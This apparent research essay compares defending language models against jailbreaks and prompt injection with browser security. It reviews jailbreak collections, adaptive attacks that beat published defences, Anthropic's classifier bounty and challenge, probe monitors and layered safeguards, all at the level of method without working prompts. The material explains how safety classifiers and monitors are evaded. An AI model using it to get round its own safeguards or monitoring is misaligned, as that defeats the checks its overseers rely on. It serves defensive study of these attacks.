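Schulhoff rejects the comparison in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early worldwide prompt injection contest, and writes that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." Programmers can be almost certain that a bug they fixed is gone, but after training a model to resist an attack, developers can be almost certain that the problem remains. Schulhoff also estimates that a model like GPT-5 has a one followed by a million zeros possible prompts, so a filter that caught 99% of attacks would still miss more than anyone could test.

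The numbers of possible prompts and possible web pages are both astronomical, so the number of prompts is only weak evidence that models are harder to defend than browsers. Browser makers can cope because many malicious pages depend on the same mistake in the browser's code. If a function fails to check the length of a list, adding one line stops every page that exploits the omission, including pages nobody has written yet. No one knows of an equivalent line in a language model, so developers train the model on examples of an attack and hope that it learns the right general lesson. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that models learn an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, and that attackers can always exploit its errors, though developers can make this difficult.

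Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's success against the Amazon technique fits the first claim. The second claim matters more, and a high score against one known technique isn't enough to show whether it's true. Anthropic itself says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

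CivAI's *The security problem with AI browsers* calls prompt injection "extremely similar" to code injection, in which an attacker supplies data that a program runs as code. In SQL injection, for example, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor types something that changes the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as an instruction.

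David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that models may never have such a fix. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, since all it does is predict the next piece of text. Developers can train a model to respect labels that mark some text as data, but this separation is learned behavior that an attacker may be able to override. David C would treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when someone confuses it.

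Williams-King and colleagues would agree with much of this. Both sides blame the missing boundary between instructions and data, and neither expects patches to create one. They disagree about whether a better design could. Williams-King and colleagues point to research on AI systems with formal safety guarantees. But Chrome's developers could adopt Rust because it already worked, and nobody has a comparable replacement for a large language model.

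### Defining a harmful answer

Browser engineers can define quite precisely what an attacker must not be able to do. For example, a web page that starts the calculator on someone's computer has clearly escaped the sandbox. But it is much harder to define which answers a model must not give.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, raised this problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from the GPT-4 era. His field had spent ten years trying to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers. An attacker can, for example, change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier labels it guacamole. Researchers had a clear goal and wrote more than 9,000 papers, but they made little progress. In one demonstration, Carlini changed a single character in the test of a published defence, and the model's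 accuracy under attack fell from about 100% to 5%.

Carlini said that nobody can write a mathematical function for language models that equals one when an answer explains how to build a bomb and zero otherwise, which makes it hard even to find out whether a defence works. He could test an image defence in two days, but he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He acknowledged that text might be easier to defend, since an attacker can vary a prompt in far fewer ways than an image.

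A clear definition of unsafe output wouldn't be enough to secure a model. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried the simplest definition they could think of: an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". Existing defences that retrained the model or processed its input still failed. A short program that searched each answer for the word would have enforced the rule perfectly, and browsers rely on checks of that kind. But the program would let through "the colour you get by mixing red and blue", which gives the reader the same information as the banned word.

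The dispute over Fable 5 shows that experts can disagree about whether a break-in happened at all. The US government treated the Amazon researchers' result as grounds for export controls. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, said the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, such as fixing bugs and writing tests to confirm the fixes. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop.

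### What a provider can do that a browser maker can't

The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, while browser makers had to wait for people to install patches or restart. When the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. One flaw let an attacker control a user's session remotely in some conditions. The attacks relied partly on ordinary software bugs, so the quick fix may show how fast OpenAI can repair software more than how fast it can repair a model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone after the government's order, and redeployed it with a new classifier about two and a half weeks after that order. No browser maker could have withdrawn software already on people's computers in this way.

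Attackers can test a browser exploit privately for months, but they have to send every attempt on a hosted model to its provider. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to hone an attack, so a company that logs failed attempts may notice before one works. Logging helps less if the attacker practises on a different model first, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. This is one reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share reports of jailbreaks.

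Providers can also keep their defences private. Epoch AI's researchers built attacks on Firefox from its published fixes, whereas a company can replace a classifier without publishing anything. But secrecy protects models less than it used to. According to CNAS, closed models had been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their internal workings. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a strong attack that needs only the model's responses.

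These advantages, along with the power to close accounts, depend on the provider running the model. Once a provider releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy that the provider can't see, change or switch off.

### Cheap attempts and other models

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that a defence that works 70% of the time means, to an attacker, "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works." If the attempts are independent, at least one of the four succeeds 76% of the time. A model that resists 70% of attacks may be a scientific advance over one that resists none, yet make almost no difference to an attacker.

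Schulhoff adds that in live contests, filters made attacks take somewhat longer but didn't deter people from getting through. This is weak evidence about criminals, because people enter such contests wanting to break something, and a fraudster might well give up sooner.

Jailbreakers also have more alternatives than browser attackers do. A thief who wants a particular Chrome user's passwords gains nothing by breaking Firefox, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can ask another model. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, and all eight could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others have made a similar claim. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security leaders who opposed the government's restrictions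 did so in an open letter.

AISI measured the gap more systematically and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays near the new figure, even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep a given level of hacking ability from the public for only about half a year. That delay could still be valuable, because defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws in the meantime.

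### Why a sandbox can't contain an answer

A sandbox works because a program has to request what it needs. When Chrome's renderer requests a file, the browser process can refuse without knowing what the file is for. An AI agent also has to make a request to send an email or run a command, and the system running it can refuse in the same way. Anthropic describes containment for its agents as controlling what an agent can do, instead of supervising what it does. For example, if an agent can connect only to approved addresses, an attacker who hijacks it may have nowhere to send a stolen file.

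Chrome lets even a renderer that an attacker fully controls display a picture, because the person looking at the screen is the one Chrome is trying to protect. In a jailbreak, that person is the attacker, who wants the text on the screen and needs no further permission to understand it. Even on a computer with no files and no connection except the chat, a model could explain how to make a poison.

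The sandbox helps a little more against cyberattacks. A provider can stop its agent from contacting a victim's computers, but an attacker can copy the code the agent writes and run it elsewhere. This extra work may stop a novice but probably not a professional.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* treats protecting the computer very differently from preventing inappropriate text. To protect the computer, Chrome's developers must assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and they must sandbox models that process complicated data from untrusted sources. For inappropriate text, Chrome's security team, despite its experience with containment, offers no sandbox and suggests only "reasonable safety filters" and a way for users to report bad output.

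A provider also can't take back a harmful answer. Blocking the jailbreak that produced it doesn't remove the instructions from people who already have them. Some browser attacks are just as permanent, such as the theft of a document, but victims can limit the damage from others by changing a stolen password or removing a malicious program.

### What containment can mean for a chat model

Containment for a chat model has to limit what a person can learn from it after a jailbreak succeeds. Providers can attempt this in several ways, some of which resemble a sandbox more than others.

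Screening the output comes closest to the browser approach in principle. The provider assumes that an attacker may have fooled the model and uses a separate classifier to check the answer, much as Chrome's browser process checks requests from a renderer. But the browser process mostly checks facts, such as which site a renderer belongs to, while the classifier has to judge meaning. Chromium's guidelines forbid developers from using a model to make untrusted data safe, because the attacker may control that model's output too. By that standard, a classifier that reads an attacker's text is a useful obstacle but not a security boundary.

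Fallback does not activate when an attacker gets past the classifier, so it does less to contain attacks than it might seem to. Its main benefit is that it makes it practical for the provider to block more.

Closing accounts can limit how much an attacker learns, but much less so when the attacker can easily get another account. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the provider catches 2% of uses and a new account costs $20. Someone who needs 200 answers has less than a 2% chance of getting them all from one account. But the attacker keeps the answers from each closed account, so the whole project costs only about four accounts, or $80.

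Tiered access is partly an attempt to solve that problem. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as making ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. The hardest category is high-risk work that professionals do every day, including writing exploits and testing a client's defences. Anthropic says it expects to block this work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

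Checking users' identity avoids some of the difficulty of judging text, but how well it contains a jailbreak depends on which model unverified users get. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it has the same dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. A Chrome renderer, by contrast, doesn't have access to the user's files.

Limiting capability is the nearest equivalent to that. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. A provider could serve the public a weaker model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training (unlearning). Unlearning is not yet reliable. The NCSC and AISI, quoted in Parsons (2026), *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, include it among safeguards that attackers can bypass.

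Limiting a model's capabilities also hurts honest users more than a sandbox does. Web pages rarely need to read a visitor's private files, so Chrome could block that access without most people noticing. But finding software flaws takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix them or exploit them. Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), says the ability the Amazon researchers used "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Limits on capability seem more promising for subjects such as making nerve agents, where few people have a legitimate need for the details.

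### Borrowing the reporting system

AI companies may be able to copy the institutions of software security even where they can't copy the technology. Since 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has collected reports of software flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and then published the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks.

Most AI companies fall far short of this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given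 instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The NCSC supports this part of the comparison, despite David C's warning about SQL injection. It worked with AISI to publish *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting software disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies think public reporting programmes could help, but warn that sorting the reports may take a lot of work. This support is compatible with David C's warning, since outside reports can be useful even if no fix is complete. Publication is harder for AI than for software, because a researcher can usually describe a software flaw safely once most people have the patch, but a description of a partly fixed jailbreak may help someone find a version that still works.

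### Five predictions

If the defence of models is following the browser's path, five things should happen:

1. Single fixes should fail against adaptive attackers. When a provider blocks one jailbreak, people should soon find others that work in a similar way. Schulhoff and David C expect this too, so it can't show that browsers are a better guide than their critics allow. A fix that held for years against determined attackers would count against both views.

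2. Additional layers should raise the measured cost of an attack. This is a better test, because Schulhoff thinks filters barely slow attackers down. The increase should show up in the time or money that skilled people spend on finding a jailbreak, and not merely in a lower success rate for attacks written before the new layer existed.

3. Prices for attacks should appear. While hobbyists can find jailbreaks in an afternoon and post them online, few people have a reason to pay for one. As discovery gets harder, bounties should rise and private buyers should begin to compete with them. Fixed bounties and advertisements won't be enough to establish this, for the same reasons that broker price lists say little about how hard Chrome is to break.

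4. Attackers should move to weaker targets. Criminals should increasingly use open-weight models or poorly guarded hosted ones, and attack the best-defended models mainly for help they can't get elsewhere. If they keep working on the best-defended models for ordinary tasks, the defences probably cost them very little.

5. Designs should begin to separate privileges. Chrome's developers took power away from the code that reads strangers' web pages, and developers of AI agents should do the same to the model that reads strangers' text. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) already analyses AI browsers by dividing them into zones that need controls between them. David C recommends a simple rule for agents, which is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For chat models the prediction is weaker,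 because a provider can separate users from one another but can't separate an answer from its reader.

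## Experiments that attack model defences

Experiments can test the first two predictions, that single fixes fail against adaptive attackers and that extra layers make attacks take more effort, but the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A defence that stops nearly every jailbreak in a published collection may stop very few from an attacker who has studied the defence.

### Refusal training and the first patches

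Early chatbots relied mainly on refusal training. People rated a model's answers, and the developer trained the model to give more of the answers they preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how people got around this training during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks posted by 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

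The researchers tried a selection of the jailbreaks on six models, with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity. With one, it answered 52% on average, and the most effective jailbreak got an answer every time. Across all 13 subjects, the average success rate was 68.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 97% of questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak.

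Jailbreak success rates barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, but the average fell to 10.3% in the November version, although OpenAI hadn't announced a new safeguard. When Shen and colleagues combined the old jailbreaks with a harmless question, such as the sum of one and one, the model refused to answer that question too. The safeguard had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreaks, whatever the user was asking for. This is more like Chrome blocking a list of known malicious websites than fixing the flaw those sites exploit.

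Slightly altering the same jailbreaks raised the average success rate to as much as 38.8%. The best one went from 47.7% to 85.7%, and fewer than ten alterations were usually enough to beat the original rate. Three little-known jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

### Generalising from a few jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers use each jailbreak they see to help block others like it. They pointed out that people had broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and suggested that providers plan for new jailbreaks and respond quickly. In their method, the provider watches for successful jailbreaks and has a language model write many imitations of each one. It then trains a safety classifier on the imitations, and includes harmless requests so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything.

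To test this, the researchers used six families of jailbreak against three models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful example from each family, and another model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family. Retraining the classifier on these examples cut the success rate of new jailbreaks from the same families by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested variants of each family that weren't represented in the examples, to simulate attackers who modify a blocked jailbreak. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15.

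Most of this improvement came from the imitations. When trained on only the original examples, the classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when trained with the maximum number of imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the jailbreaks. The rules worked well on familiar jailbreaks but noticeably worse on the variants, much as OpenAI's 2023 safeguard had.

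The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, partly because the researchers trained it on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals. A provider might therefore see more false positives from its own users.

These results are much better than those of the 2023 patch, but the variants were fixed in advance and nobody attacked the retrained classifier itself. Even a 15-fold reduction in success rate may not stop a persistent attacker, because someone who used to succeed on every second try would still succeed about once in 30 tries.

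Rapid response also depends on the provider noticing the jailbreak. The experiment assumed that the provider could identify harmful answers after sending them, but not while the model was writing them. Like Clymer and colleagues' approach, rapid response works best against harms that require long use of a jailbroken model. Peng and colleagues add that it would help if people tended to try new jailbreaks on trivial requests first, such as getting the model to swear.

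### Published defences against adaptive attackers

By 2025 researchers had published many defences, often reporting that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested these defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Schulhoff, who criticised the comparison with software bugs.

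The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences were of four kinds:

| Kind of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mark which text to trust | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test of whether someone has hijacked the model | MELON | 95% |

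A standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four detectors in the study, and the other three each let through more than 90% of attacks. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request removed, and raises an alarm if the agent tries the same actions. Its designers assumed that attackers wouldn't know about the second run. Attackers succeeded 95% of the time when they knew about it, and still succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't.

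The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively broke every defence, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since hundreds of people attacked the same cases and only one had to succeed. Still, the result means that a defence can pass a demanding automated test and fail when the public attacks it.

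This is strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor measure of a defence's strength. It is weaker evidence about the resources an attack requires, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The automated attacks on the detectors also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a provider would normally keep private. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, but the two aimed at jailbreaks did no better.

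Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They tested research defences and one commercial product, Google's Model Armor, but not the full set of protections that a large provider puts around its own model.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts jailbreak defences by when they act. A defence can screen the request, add instructions to it, change the model through training, intervene while the model writes, or check the finished answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect a model that already has refusal training by screening the request and monitoring the answer as the model writes it.

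Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written list it calls a "constitution". The version for chemical weapons includes forbidden categories, such as buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed ones, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic found the allowed list essential for avoiding false positives, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples may learn to flag chemistry in general.

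A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs reword and translate these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and attacks that a model invented, then trains the classifiers on all of it. The company can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

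The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. It produces a new score after each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the estimated probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

A single high score ends the answer, and the classifier can't change its mind later. Anthropic builds this into the training. If s_t is the classifier's score after token t, the training process judges the classifier on this prediction:

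p_t = (1 − ω)s_t + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at zero, so at first the classifier learns to score an answer at each token. As ω rises to one, a high score early in a harmless answer is penalized at every later token, so the classifier learns to avoid false alarms. Starting with ω at one would make training unstable, since the classifier would learn only from its highest score in each answer.

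### Tests of the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty programme. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and counted 183 of them as active. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on this over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

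A language model graded the answers against a list of the details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When success required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

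Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic would reply that dangerous projects have many steps. It assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant, who got six fully detailed answers across all reports. Someone with a ten-step project would then get detailed answers to every step only 0.6% of the time. Anthropic offers this calculation only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could retry or look up a missing step elsewhere.

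Many of the high-scoring reports had exploited the grading, and their answers were less useful than their scores suggested. One report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak had actually benefited from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A browser's sandbox can also fail through a bug in the code that enforces it.

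The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses nearly half of all requests is much easier to secure, so the thousands of hours of testing provide little evidence about the security of a version that Anthropic could sell.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on chemical weapons questions with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no classifiers, and 4.4% with the classifiers. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model with no refusal training, so the 86% is not a typical rate for jailbreaks. An attacker picking at random from the remaining prompts would need about 23 tries to get one answer past the classifiers. The test did not adapt the prompts to the defence.

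Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone, and the share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, but it would amount to 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. Those figures are for chemical weapons alone. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

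Anthropic also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme:

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting rate is low probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. But these were old prompts, so the table can't show how attackers would have adapted to each combination.

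### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to get through one level at a time. Most did not pass any level. According to Anthropic, the 339 who passed at least one spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close to finding one, but had to supply part of the last answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions.

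The participants had some help that a criminal wouldn't get. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. But the prizes were modest, and people with more at stake might have kept going for longer than a week.

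The challenge therefore partly supports both predictions. Skilled people had to work for days on a system whose underlying model complied with most of the prompts in the automated test, but one of them still found a universal jailbreak.

### Screening the whole exchange

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. The first version checked requests and answers separately, but some answers look harmless without the request. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then rechecks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

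The exchange classifier required about 50% more computing power than the old classifiers. To save money, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of it that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with something cheaper still, a probe. As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

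p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between zero and one. The provider has to learn *w* and *b* from examples, but the model has already calculated *a*. In Anthropic's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

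Each training label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin the same way as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat the shared opening as a sign of harm. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

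In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that guarding Claude Opus 4 this way takes about 1% more computation. In a month of background testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

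Probes may also partly solve the problem of layers that share a weakness. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Anthropic also says that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a simpler probe on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. It blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the requests from an attack program that had adapted to it. The program could check every draft against the probe, which Anthropic's customers can't do. Even so, the experiment suggests that a probe's strength depends partly on secrecy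 and on how few attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

Other developers use probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and only later to detect misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) extends them to requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe applies one fixed policy to one model, so a provider would need a new probe for each policy. Covering biological weapons would also require new training data and tests.

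### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Anthropic tested four defence designs with outside red teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Traffic refused |
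|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and probably reliable, but most of the drop in refusals must have come from something other than the new design. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points it reported in 2025. However, its own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

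The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because there were so few jailbreaks. 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks at the old design's rate, and about two at the rate for either of the two intermediate systems. Finding only one is encouraging but might be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, and the designs didn't all guard the same model.

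Anthropic reports that red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is, nobody in the programme submitted a method that answered all eight questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model. The one high-risk jailbreak still answered at least six of the eight, after 30 hours of work.

That jailbreak might have been universal under the definition in a footnote to the same paper, which requires success on "a majority of target queries". Six out of eight would satisfy that. *AI Security Leaderboard* uses a threshold of more than 75% of requests in a domain, which would require seven out of eight. The result also covers only questions about weapons of mass destruction and people willing to work for a maximum reward of $35,000.

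The choice of testers affects the result. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, an intermediate system, but experts outside the programme did. Anthropic says this took them substantial effort and automated tools. It is reasonable to expect that such experts could also find a universal jailbreak for the final system until they have tried and failed.

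Later work has defeated layered systems of this kind, including classifiers that companies had deployed, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports.

A jailbreak can make a model worse at its work, which limits what the attacker gains. When Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But Zhu and colleagues' main finding was that more capable models lose less. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on standard tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

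### Which layers add protection

If providers can't rely on any single layer, they need to know which combinations are worth using. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests combinations of defences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. The defences require no training, so a small company could add them to an existing model.

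Two of the defences act on the input. One marks the user's message as data that the model shouldn't follow as instructions, and the other restates the model's safety rules. The output check gives the answer back to the same model in a fresh conversation, without the user's message, to classify as harmful or harmless.

The researchers first used 300 fixed prompts. On Qwen, the attack success rate was 34.0% with no defence and 20.3% with the better of the two input defences. Combining both input defences lowered it only to 18.3%, but adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the second input defence lowered the rate by about one percentage point and the output check by about two.

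Input defences of this kind depend on the model following an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text, so they tend to fail together. In a later test on Qwen, 73% of the harmful requests that got past one input defence also got past the other. The output check doesn't depend on that instruction, and it runs without the attacker's message, which could otherwise influence it.

The output check also caused fewer false positives. With all the layers in place, Qwen refused 19.6% of harmless requests, up from 9.6%, and Llama refused 25.6%, up from 8.0%. The test used harmless requests that sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrong refusals and four of Llama's 64. A provider might therefore get much of the protection with fewer wrong refusals by keeping the output check and weakening the input defences.

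The researchers then let an automated attacker make up to ten attempts at each request, and the success rates rose sharply:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
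| All layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The full set of layers was the best defence in every column, but how much it helped depended on the model. This kind of output check is limited by how well the model recognises harm in its own answers, and Llama may be better at this. On Llama, the full set's lead over the simple reminder was small enough to be chance. Llama's two input defences looked equally good against the fixed prompts but differed greatly once the attacker could retry.

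Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts. When the researchers hid Qwen's replies on a sample of 100 requests, the attacker still defeated the full set of layers on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. That difference could be chance, so making refusals uninformative may help less than the economic models suggest. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 64% of requests, but they succeeded on only 45%. The attempts therefore weren't independent, and some requests are evidently hard to get answered however often the attacker tries.

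To save money, an earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system runs the same risk, because an exchange that the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier. This is why Anthropic set the first stage of its earlier two-stage design to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests, and accepted many false alarms as a result.

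Some layers of defence add almost no protection against an attacker who adapts to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the language model Vicuna, one at a time, against an attack program that adapted to each. The program succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model, a separate language model that checks both requests and answers. One other safeguard reduced the rate to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. One of those five, a filter for unusual text, had blocked all 100 prompts from a different kind of attack.

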